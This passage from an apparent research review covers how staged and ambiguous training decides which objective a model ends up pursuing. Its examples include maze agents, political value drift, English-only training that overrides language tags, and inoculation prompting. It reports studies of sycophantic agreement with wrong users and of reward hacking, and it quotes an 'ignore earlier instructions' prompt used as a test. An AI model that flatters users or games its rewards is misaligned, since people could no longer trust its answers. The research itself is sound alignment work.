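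- φ describes an object as a list of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks.
- w is the list of ten numbers that training changes.
- S is a table of feature salience. It determines how strongly w affects the value of each feature, and therefore how quickly the agent learns to value it.

The value of an object is

v = φ·Sw,

which means that the values of its features are added together. If the maze contains only this object, the probability p that the agent reaches it is e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching A, reaching B and reaching neither are in the ratio e^(v_A) : e^(v_B) : 1.

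The model simulates training as an attempt to raise

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term is the probability of reaching the target. The second, h(p), is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. It keeps p from approaching 1, which allows for agents that sometimes fail. A larger τ means less reliable agents.

To find how training changes w, one multiplies three derivatives. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and the derivative of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The gradient is therefore

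(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

Two consequences follow. While the agent trains on one target without a distractor, w moves only in the direction Sᵀφ. It also stops moving when v reaches 1/τ. All the settings of w at which this happens form a plane, φ·Sw = 1/τ, and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore takes w to the nearest point on the plane, an operation known as projection:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ.

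A second stage starts from the w left by the first stage and projects it onto the plane for the new target. The size of the change depends on 1/τ − v_old, the gap between the target's final value and its current value. If features learned earlier already give the new target a high value, the gap is small and the agent learns little, as in blocking. Brown and Young's simulation takes 100 small steps in each stage, so it gets close to the projection but doesn't always reach it exactly.

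### A worked case

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the fitted model. Suppose there are only two features, a shape and a colour, with S = diag(2, 1), so the shape has salience 2, the colour has salience 1 and neither affects the other. Let 1/τ = 2, and let both entries of w start at zero.

The ambiguous stage rewards reaching an object that has both features, so φ = (1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The gap is 2 − 0 = 2. Training therefore moves w to 2/5 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). Multiplying by the saliences gives values of 1.6 for the shape and 0.4 for the colour. The shape has twice the colour's salience but gets four times its value, because salience affects both how far w moves and how much that movement changes the value.

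In the disambiguating test, one object has only the shape and another has only the colour. When the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the shape with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%.

If the agent has already practised the colour until its value is 2, the object with both features has a value of 2 from the start. That value already matches the reward, so the ambiguous stage changes nothing. In the test, the agent chooses the colour about 88% of the time.

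If earlier practice raised the colour's value only to 1, its value starts 1 higher than the shape's. The ambiguous stage then adds 0.8 to the shape's value and 0.2 to the colour's, and the learner chooses the colour about 60% of the time.

| Colour value before the ambiguous stage | Shape value after | Colour value after | Result of direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Shape wins 77% |
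| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Colour wins 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Colour wins 88% |

If the colour starts at 0.75, the two features end up equal. Below that, the model favours the shape because it is more salient, and above it, the model favours the colour because of the earlier practice. The same ambiguous data can therefore lead to either objective.

In the real mazes, agents could not train on a colour alone, because every object also had a shape, but the formula still applies. Suppose every shape has salience 2 and every colour salience 1, and an agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. After the first stage, red has a value of 0.4 and the diamond shape 1.6. The red cross therefore starts at 0.4, which leaves a gap of 1.6, and the second stage adds 0.32 to red and 1.28 to the cross shape. The final values are 1.6 for the diamond shape, 1.28 for the cross shape and 0.72 for red.

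An agent trained only on the red cross would value crosses at 1.6 and red at 0.4. The earlier stage therefore raised the value of red, reduced how much the agent learned to value crosses, and left diamonds at their full value. Reversing the stages would give values of 1.6 for crosses and 1.28 for diamonds. If the first target had been a blue diamond, it would have shared no feature with the red cross, and the order would have made no difference.

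In this example, crosses still have a higher value than red. With the saliences that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, again starting from zero, the formula gives red about 1.1 and crosses about 0.4 after the two stages. Training on the red cross alone gives red about 0.5 and crosses about 1.0. Under the fitted model, training on red diamonds first therefore gives red the higher value instead of crosses. The fitted saliences also explain why the exceptional agent preferred red to diamonds, because diamonds are the least salient of the four trained shapes and less salient than red.

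### How well does the model predict the agents' choices?

The fitted S has nonzero off-diagonal entries, which represent cases where training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on diamonds tends to raise the value of circles and lower that of rings. Without these entries, the model's predictions were noticeably worse.

Brown and Young measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of reaching one object, the other or neither. Zero would be a perfect prediction. They compared the model with versions that ignored part of the agents' history:

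| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because the model had to predict the effect of a second stage when no agent in the data used to fit it had one. The version that used only the last stage achieved 59% of the full model's reduction in error, measured against treating all outcomes as equally likely. Adding the first stage but ignoring the order raised this to 91%. An agent's earlier practice therefore mattered, but the order of practice mattered much less on average.

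Order has a small effect on average but a large effect on some agents. In the formula, order matters mainly when the two targets share exactly one feature, as they did for 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture order effects.

The model was fitted only to agents trained without distractors, but it also predicted the behavior of agents trained with them, with an error of 0.154. A distractor can provide evidence about which feature earns the reward, which a single target does not. If the target is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, going to any cross no longer guarantees the reward. In the model, the distractor lowers the value of its own features, which cancels most of the gain for crosses and leaves most of the gain for red.

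These results may not generalise far, because all the agents used the same convolutional network, reinforcement learning algorithm and kind of maze. Each agent also had only one random seed. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for this, but differences between individual agents, such as those trained on the red diamond and the red cross, could be due to chance. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it could not represent an agent that pursued red crosses but no other red objects or crosses.

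The persistence of earlier values also largely follows from how the model is set up. If S is diagonal, a second stage of training cannot change the value of any feature that its target lacks, however long the stage lasts. In a real network, further training could gradually erase such values. Brown and Young note that much longer training might reduce the influence of both salience and earlier values.

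### Language models trained in stages

The closest studies of language models also use staged training, but the data in the later stages are not ambiguous in quite the same way. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on example conversations and then on preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

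The example conversations quickly set the models' positions. Real chatbot conversations, which were mostly neutral on these topics, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration. Another set, written by a language model, instead made it 15 points more supportive.

Later training on two popular preference datasets changed these positions little in most cases. The better and worse answers in a pair usually differed in length, tone or style, but hardly at all in position. A model can learn to prefer better-written answers while holding either position, so the first stage determined which one it kept. Still, on climate change, one method increased supportive answers by 27 points, a large shift given how little the paired answers differed in position.

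Bhatia and colleagues then created pairs in which the answers took opposite positions, to test whether the models had kept their positions only because the data were uninformative. The result depended on the training method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, left a Llama model's support for immigration almost unchanged even when the data favoured opposition. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, moved the model partway towards the favoured position.

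The PPO result provides little evidence about how strongly a network's existing values resist change. In language models, PPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of the stage. Weakening this penalty allowed larger changes, so some of the persistence comes from a deliberate constraint in the training method. The maze agents, however, kept their earlier values without such a penalty.

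Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the earlier training more systematically in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 11 different mixtures of those answers, producing 11 starting models. Among the answers that matched one side's, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the models. They then trained each model further on new mixtures.

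Supervised fine-tuning on an approximately balanced mixture removed the earlier preference from all 11 models, whereas DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to that preference. Combining DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, preserved even more of it. In some models, no mixture in the last stage could restore an even balance.

In a balanced mixture, half of the examples support one side and half support the other. They contradict each other instead of fitting both, so the mixture is not ambiguous in the usual sense. The loss functions explain why the methods treat such data so differently. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstrated answer. When two answers appear equally often, its loss is lowest at a probability of 50% for each, so the balanced data clearly favor an even split.

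DPO instead measures how far the odds between two answers have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that began the stage. Call this change Δ, on a logarithmic scale. When half of the pairs favour each answer, the average loss is

−½ ln σ(βΔ) − ½ ln σ(−βΔ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a positive constant. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where the model has not changed at all. For DPO, balanced pairs are thus as uninformative as ambiguous examples are for a Bayesian learner, and the preference from the earlier stage remains.

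GRPO may preserve a preference through a process closer to what happened in the mazes. It learns from differences in reward between the answers a model samples, so a model that almost always gives the same answer gets a weak training signal. Liu and colleagues propose this mechanism to explain another of their results, that training paths ending in GRPO exaggerate an imbalance in the data less than other paths do.

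They also found that earlier training affected models in ways their current answers did not reveal. Among models that now favoured Democratic answers, they compared those that had started out Democratic, neutral or Republican. After three training stages, further fine-tuning on Republican answers reversed 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had always leaned Democratic, 41% in those that had started neutral and 83% in those that had started Republican. After two stages, the rates were much closer together, at 26%, 29% and 37%.

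Prompts had a different effect. In the two-stage models, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer reversed 39% of answers when the model had started neutral, but only 2% when it had started Republican. The earlier preference therefore did not return under every kind of pressure. These comparisons cover one model and one political divide, but they show that two models that give similar answers can differ in how easily further training changes them.

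The order of training can also matter. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained with DPO to prefer helpful answers and harmless answers, one objective after the other. It measures the margin by which a model favours the better answer under each objective. Training on helpfulness second reduced the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, while training on harmlessness second reduced the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. The models still chose the better answer under the earlier objective slightly more often than chance, in 61.4% and 55.4% of cases respectively. Here too, the second stage contained evidence against the first objective, since training on either objective alone had pushed accuracy on the other below 50%.

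None of these experiments has the means-and-end structure of Hubinger's proposal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer, although it changes only the contents of a long conversation, not the model's weights. Its agents managed share portfolios under an assigned goal, such as minimising emissions, and spent part of the task pursuing an instrumental goal before they were supposed to return to the assigned one. The longer they pursued the instrumental goal, the more often the goals they stated at the end differed from the assigned goal. Some stated a mixture of the two, and their measured behaviour drifted too. In that setting, pursuing the instrumental goal tended to displace the goal it was supposed to serve, as the sceptics had predicted for Minecraft.

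## Can ambiguous training replace an objective the model already follows?

Ambiguous training sometimes replaces an objective that a large language model already follows reliably, even though the new data never contradict it. For example, a model that used to answer in whatever language the prompt specified may, after training only on prompts that call for English, answer in English even when the prompt specifies Spanish. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, would keep its earlier odds on the two objectives, and the maze agents kept much of what they had learned to value.

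### Training a model on what it already does

Xu, Westover and colleagues ran many small experiments of this kind in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, mostly on a 235-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen. They call the method behaviour-compatible training. In one setting, each training prompt has a tag that sets the language to English and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. An answer in English fits both "use the language in the tag" and "always answer in English". The test prompts set the language to Spanish, so the two objectives require different answers.

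The researchers gave the model no special training beforehand. It already obeyed the tag because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. It followed the training prompts at least 95% of the time from the start, and this rate did not rise during training, so the examples taught it almost nothing about which language to use on those prompts. But after training, it tended to answer in English when the tag specified Spanish.

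The training answers came from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that also obeys Spanish tags, so Qwen can't have learned to ignore the tags by copying it. The training produced a behaviour that neither model had at the start. In a similar setting, Qwen trained on requests for answers in English and in capital letters, and then answered in English when a prompt asked for Spanish in capitals.

A model that has broken down would also stop following instructions. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a run as a replacement (they call this "transfer") only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They later made this condition stricter.

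Adding ordinary instruction-following examples did not protect the original behaviour. In one comparison, they made up 90% of the training data, so each step contained a tenth as many ambiguous examples. If each ambiguous example had the same effect as before, replacement should have taken ten times as many steps. Most runs took longer, but less than ten times as long, so each ambiguous example had, if anything, a slightly larger effect.

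### Why another model's answers have a stronger effect

Training on answers written by another model is called off-policy fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compared it with self-distillation, in which the model trains on answers it wrote before training began, and with reinforcement learning under two reward functions. Every method replaced instruction-following in some settings, but off-policy fine-tuning did so most often. The researchers did not choose their settings at random, so the exact rates mean little, though they think strong trends should still be visible.

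The comparison used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) and number of steps for each method, which may put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains, reinforcement learning provides a roughly fixed amount of information per answer, while supervised training provides some for every token. The model also already does what the training prompts ask, so it can learn little from the reward.

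There is independent evidence that the source of the answers matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When the two methods reached the same skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's other scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The size of the loss depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A curve based on this divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and for 96% in a smaller experiment with images.

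In the image experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so there were many equally correct ways to label the pictures. Reinforcement learning tended to reach a solution close to the network's original answers, because it can only strengthen answers the network already gives. Supervised labels could pull the network towards a distant solution. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

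This would explain why GPT-4o mini's answers changed Qwen more than Qwen's own did. Even when both models answer in English, they word their answers differently, and learning GPT-4o mini's wording changes Qwen's weights. Xu and colleagues also found that the number of steps needed depended on which model wrote the answers. But distance from the original answers explains only how much a model changes, not why it would start ignoring a language tag.

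### Flags that never vary

Replacement was most reliable when the prompt contained a rule that depended on a flag, and the flag had the same value throughout training. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, then gave a value of x. In training, x was always below 0.9. When test prompts gave a value above 0.9, the model still wrote like a child. Off-policy fine-tuning made the model ignore the flag in almost every setting of this type. The model also ignored the flag when it was a year, with 2025 in training and 2026 in the test.

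To check whether the flag mattered, the researchers removed the rule from some of these settings and instead asked directly for one style in training and the other in the test. Replacement became much less common, and self-distillation had much less effect. They had written the flag versions for an earlier project, before they suspected that flags mattered, so they are unlikely to have chosen examples that favoured this result.

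In the version with a flag, the rule stays the same between training and test and only a number or a word in the prompt changes, whereas in the version without one, the test prompt contains a different instruction. Xu and colleagues suggest that an objective may be unusually easy to replace when the training and test prompts are nearly identical, and they advise repeating such experiments with reworded prompts.

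The model usually kept following instructions if the tag took several values in training. After training on examples tagged English, French or German, it also obeyed a Spanish tag. Always answering in one language would have given wrong answers in training, so the model had to keep using the tag. The rule "obey the tag unless it says Spanish" would also have fitted the data, but the model did not learn that exception.

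However, the model keeps following the tag only if the tag's values differ enough in training. When the tag varied only between English, British English and Scottish English, training did replace instruction-following, and the model answered in some kind of English when the tag was Spanish. Ignoring the tag would have increased its training loss only slightly, since all three values required nearly the same language.

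### Small changes that reverse the result

Other results depended on seemingly minor details. The table shows six settings in which the training prompts never contradicted the model's original objective of following instructions.

| Training prompts ask for | Test prompts ask for | Did training replace instruction-following? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Yes |
| Spanish | English | No |
| English, French or German | Spanish | No |
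| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Yes |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | No |
| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | Yes |

Answering in English replaced following the instruction, but answering in Spanish did not, even though the prompts were otherwise the same. Qwen has probably read much more English than Spanish, which could make always answering in English easier to learn. The researchers mention this explanation but find it unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result. It also doesn't explain all their data. In a separate study by the group, the prompt was in Spanish and contained a flag that chose between the two languages. Training with the flag set to Spanish, at a high learning rate, made the model answer in Spanish regardless of the flag.

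The results of the elephant experiments also depended on the form of the prompt. After training on plain requests to mention elephants, the model still mentioned cats when asked. But when a flag in the prompt indicated which animal to mention, training at a high learning rate made the model mention elephants regardless of the flag. The wording also determined the results of the group's trials of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour.

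Chance affected the speed of replacement too. The researchers repeated some settings ten times with the same examples in a different order, and counted the training steps until the model followed the instruction on only half of the test prompts. In the most variable setting, the largest count was nearly four times the smallest. A single run can therefore show that replacement is possible, but gives only a rough idea of how much training replacement takes.

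### The effect of the learning rate

In the separate study, the researchers tested learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. They again used the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The settings included the animal flag, the Spanish flag and a set of prompts about capital letters, in which the researchers asked for proper capitalisation during training and all capitals during testing.

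In these settings, a model trained with steps a tenth the size needed far more than ten times as many steps to replace its original behaviour. Suppose a high learning rate replaces the behaviour after 100 steps. At a tenth of that rate, proportional scaling predicts replacement after about 1,000 steps. Across the settings, the low-rate runs were between 4 and 56 times as long as this kind of calculation predicts, equivalent to 4,000 to 56,000 steps in the example, and in general they still had not replaced the original behaviour.

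Repeated runs of one setting differed by a factor of nearly four, so chance could explain the smallest of these gaps but not the largest. A researcher who tried only a standard learning rate might therefore conclude that instruction-following survives ambiguous training, when training at a higher rate would have replaced it fairly quickly.

Higher learning rates also do more damage to other abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that larger rates could improve Llama 3.1 8B's performance on new tasks but caused substantial losses in its earlier abilities. Xu and colleagues' models also lost abilities in many settings when trained at high rates. However, training on about 40 answers to competition problems often restored most of the lost reasoning ability without bringing back the original instruction-following. Xu and colleagues conclude that the high rates suppressed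 these abilities instead of erasing them.

It is less clear why a low rate needs so many steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a limit on how much a model can forget in a single step, proportional to

η × √L,

where η is the learning rate and L the loss on the current batch of examples. If η is ten times smaller and there are ten times as many steps, the sum of these limits stays about the same, provided the loss falls along the same path. So the formula allows for more forgetting at high rates but gives no reason for a gap this large.

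Random variation between batches might be the explanation. Each batch pushes the weights partly in a random direction, and these random pushes often cancel out. After t steps, they move the weights a typical distance proportional to η × √t, where η is the learning rate. If η is ten times smaller, moving the weights as far takes 100 times as many steps, rather than the ten times expected if steps rose in proportion to the cut in η. That tenfold difference is within the range the researchers found. The study did not test this explanation, which also leaves open why random movement would damage obedience to the tag before it damages other abilities.

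### Larger models changed more easily

Xu and colleagues found that, across several sizes of Qwen, the original behaviour was more likely to be replaced in larger models. They had expected the opposite, because earlier work had found that behaviours tied to a particular trigger were more robust in larger models.

The researchers are not fully confident in this trend. The best learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning should hardly depend on size in these models, but that may not be true for behaviour-compatible training. If larger models respond more strongly to a given learning rate, the comparison partly measures the effect of that rate, which was very large in the other study. They still call the result strong evidence against the claim that replacement becomes less likely as models grow. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one family of models, but the trend is a reason not to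 assume that size protects an existing objective.

### Did the models just get worse at following instructions?

A commenter, nostalgebraist, proposed a simpler explanation. Off-policy training may make a model worse at following instructions in general, and ignoring a language tag may be just one of the resulting errors. The commenter cited an experiment in which Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to a broad set of chat prompts. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell at every practical learning rate.

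Training a model on its own answers can change it. Thinking Machines suggest that this happens because each batch is a small sample, so its mix of answers differs slightly from what the model would produce on average. Training on the batch therefore changes the model a little. The answers in the dataset stay the same, so they are now, in effect, answers from a slightly different model. Self-distillation thus gradually becomes off-policy training.

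Training on unrelated material can also badly damage instruction-following. When Thinking Machines trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, it still fell to 79%. Xu and colleagues' result with added instruction-following examples therefore does not refute the objection. Other people or models wrote those examples too, so they could contribute to the same general decline.

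Xu and colleagues replied that some of their runs at high learning rates had lost more ability than they would like. But they also saw many replacements at a learning rate of 0.00005, where they would not expect a general decline, given the models' IFEval scores. In response to the comment, they counted a run as a replacement only if it also kept more than 90% of the model's original score on a set of competition problems and on FollowBench, another test of instruction-following.

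Their main conclusions stayed the same under this condition. Self-distillation compared more favorably with the other methods than before, because it did less damage to the model's abilities. Mixing in unrelated answers written by the original model also preserved abilities better, but it reduced replacement more than mixing in one of the public instruction datasets had.

Testing several abilities is a sensible way to look for a general decline, because losses in different abilities were highly correlated across training runs in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. But a model can lose up to a tenth of its FollowBench score and still pass, and its errors might be concentrated in prompts like those in the experiment.

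The pattern of results is better evidence against the objection than the threshold is. If off-policy training only made models worse at following instructions, it should not matter much whether the training tag is always English or varies among English, French and German. Training on English and training on Spanish also should not have opposite results. A weaker form of the objection remains plausible, in which off-policy training makes instruction-following slightly less reliable everywhere and the ambiguous examples determine where it fails.

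### A weight penalty in linear regression

Xu and colleagues have no general explanation for their results and doubt that a short one exists. One partial explanation they discuss is regularisation, which is any pressure in training towards simpler solutions or smaller weights. They illustrate it with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs.

The following version uses made-up numbers. Suppose a model predicts

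y = x + w × f + b,

where x is an ordinary input, f is a flag, w is the flag's weight and b is a constant. The model starts with w = 4 and b = 0. It therefore predicts x when the flag is 0 and x + 4 when the flag is 1.

If we now train the model only on examples with f = 1, where the right answer is x + 4, any w and b that add up to 4 fit the data perfectly. We also add a small penalty, λ × (w² + b²), where λ sets its strength. The starting values give w² + b² = 16, while w = 2 and b = 2 give 8, the lowest total for any pair that adds up to 4. Training therefore moves half of the flag's effect into the constant. The predictions for f = 1 stay the same, but for f = 0 the model now predicts x + 2 instead of x.

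If the penalty applies only to w, as is common in regression, the whole effect moves into the constant b. The model ends with w = 0 and b = 4, so it predicts x + 4 regardless of the flag's value. This corresponds to a language model that always behaves as if the flag had its training value.

Training with two flag values prevents this. Suppose f is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2, so the right answers are x + 4 and x + 8. With w = 2 and b = 2, the model would wrongly predict x + 6 in the second case. If the penalty is small, w must now stay close to 4 to fit the data, so the model also gives nearly the right answer for a flag of 3. Similarly, the language model obeyed a Spanish tag after training on three other languages.

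The example fits the flag results well, but it does not explain why a language model would lose the ability to read one tag before it loses other unused abilities. Training on questions about cakes gives the model no practice in competition mathematics either, yet it often kept that ability. A commenter raised a similar puzzle, asking why a model trained on history facts in capitals would learn to write everything in capitals before it lost its knowledge of science, if the pressure is to shrink weights while keeping the predictions the same.

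The learning-rate results are also hard to explain with a simple weight penalty. In the regression example, the gap between w and b is multiplied by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With λ = 0.001, the gap halves in about 34,700 steps when η = 0.01 and about 347,000 when η = 0.001. A simple weight penalty therefore predicts that a learning rate ten times smaller needs about ten times as many steps, but the language models did not show this proportional relation.

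LoRA makes a literal weight penalty an even less plausible explanation. It freezes the original weights, so a penalty on the added weights pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which was to follow the tag. If regularisation is responsible, it must come from a less direct effect of training.

### "Saving work" and lower loss

Xu and colleagues also considered a looser idea, which they call saving work. If every prompt asks for English, always using English may be easier than checking the tag. If the prompts ask for Spanish, German and Japanese, the model has to check the tag anyway, so obeying a request for Russian may take little extra work. This matches the results with fixed and varied tags, but the researchers can't say what the work consists of inside the network.

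Without such an account, it is hard to predict which behaviour would save work. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the exact wording of GPT-4o mini's answers, not just to answer in English, and ignoring the tag would not obviously make that wording easier to predict. Based on this idea, the researchers also expected reminders of the other behaviour to speed up replacement, because training would then have something to suppress. In one setting, they told the model to write formally and added that other prompts might ask it to write like a seven-year-old. Such hints made almost no difference across their matched comparisons.

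The last explanation can be tested more directly. Ignoring the instruction may slightly lower the training loss, even though the model already follows it. Suppose that mentioning capital letters in a prompt, even to forbid them, makes the model start its answer in capitals 1% of the time. A model that ignored the mention would avoid this error, and if it otherwise predicted the first word with certainty, its loss on that word would fall by about 0.01. Before any training, one could delete the instruction from the prompt and check whether the model predicts the training answers better. If it does, training should tend to make the model behave as if the instruction were missing.

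Lower loss cannot be the whole explanation, because self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers, also replaced instruction-following in some settings. On average, a model already predicts its own answers as well as any model could, so no change can lower its expected loss on fresh samples. It can still lower its loss on a fixed set of answers by memorising them, but there is no obvious reason why that would make it ignore a tag. Xu and colleagues also did not find a strong link between the shape of the loss curve and whether replacement occurred.

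## What else can tip the choice when the demonstrated actions stay the same?

Developers can influence which objective a model learns without any earlier training or changes to the actions in the data. They can change the prompts that come before those actions, or restrict what the model can represent while it learns. Changing the prompts alone can stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour, but it can also cause one, even when every final answer in the data is right. If developers can add examples on which the two objectives differ, a small share is often enough to tip the choice, though how small depends on the task and on how examples are selected during training.

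### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts to request the behaviour they do not want the model to learn. They keep the answers the same and remove the instruction when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at about the same time, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

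Adding an instruction to every training prompt can make the data ambiguous on purpose. A model fine-tuned only on Spanish answers learns to answer in Spanish. But if every prompt also tells it to speak Spanish, the same answers fit both "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to". A chat model already does the second, so it has little left to learn. Prompting the model without the instruction then tests which of the two objectives it learned.

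Tan and colleagues tried this with two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in capitalized Spanish. The table shows how often the model later showed only one trait. The first figure in each cell comes from tests with a standard prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), and the second from tests that added "Be concise".

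| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 35% / 75% | 4% / 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% / 0% | 100% / 96% |

Without an added instruction, the model learned both traits, Spanish and capitals, and rarely showed just one. When it was trained with an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters almost every time. Training with an instruction to use Spanish had a weaker effect, which depended heavily on the test prompt. Even so, the model often answered in capitalised English, which never appeared in the training data.

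Inoculation can also suppress the trait that developers want to keep. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish in the training prompts almost eliminated Spanish from the trained model's answers. It also made the model less likely to write in capital letters, and they could not identify why. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly if the training loss covers the prompt as well as the answer.

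One of Wichers and colleagues' experiments is closer to a conflict between two objectives. They trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem, and the assistant praises the user and then works through the problem. The user was always right, so "agree with the user" and "say what the calculation shows" led to the same answer. After ordinary training, the model tended to agree with users who were wrong. Most of the training prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the problems. But the wording mattered a great deal, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

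These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose models kept answering in English after training on prompts that always asked for English. But Xu and colleagues tested their models with a contrary instruction, whereas inoculation experiments usually just remove the original one. Inoculation also has an easier standard to meet, because it only has to do better than training on the same answers without the instruction, which would teach the unwanted behaviour outright.

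### Does the instruction make the answers less surprising?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Training changes a model most when the model gives the demonstrated answer a low probability. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. Blocking in animals works in a similar way.

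*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts the idea in a formula. Let π(y | C) be the original model's probability of giving answer y in context C, where C₀ is a neutral prompt and C₁ is the same prompt with the instruction. The instruction raises the answer's log-probability by

A = log π(y | C₁) − log π(y | C₀).

Let q be the probability that training aims to give the answer. Apart from a constant scale factor and a term that does not depend on the answer, what remains to be learned is log(q / π). With the instruction in place, that becomes

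log(q / π(y | C₁)) = log(q / π(y | C₀)) − A.

For example, suppose q is 0.9 and the model gives the Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.5 under the instruction. Without the instruction, the amount left to learn is log 900, or about 6.8. With it, the amount is log 1.8, or about 0.6. The formula describes only what the model still has to learn while the instruction is present. How much of that learning carries over to other prompts has to be measured in experiments.

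To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues taught the Qwen model a new association between a prompt and a trait. They first trained it to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained copies of it on German answers alone, each with a different prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the model answered in German even as Bob. After training with "You are Alice" or "You always speak German", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, training with the Alice prompt no longer kept the model from answering in German as Bob. The prompt and the German answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the first stage, where the model learned to associate Alice with German.

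The result was less clear in a second version of the test, where Alice wrote in capitals, Bob spoke Spanish, and the later training used answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct request for capitals, and the model never became likely to answer in uncapitalised Spanish.

Wichers and colleagues found further support by measuring how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, the original model had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the instructions made it reward hack. Training with them still reduced reward hacking. The instructions could have made hacking more probable without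 producing any in a sample of answers, but nobody measured this.

The instruction's meaning explains only part of its effect. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was trained on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls, and it went from naming the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time to 25%. Telling the model during training that it *hated* owls prevented the increase, while telling it that it loved birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of the effect of inoculation to training with any fixed prompt. Using a fixed prompt cannot explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues got much worse results with unrelated instructions.

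An instruction also cannot account for a behaviour unless it makes that behaviour likely. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for bad advice or general malice often failed to elicit either from models before fine-tuning, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Asking the models to play a villainous adviser worked better.

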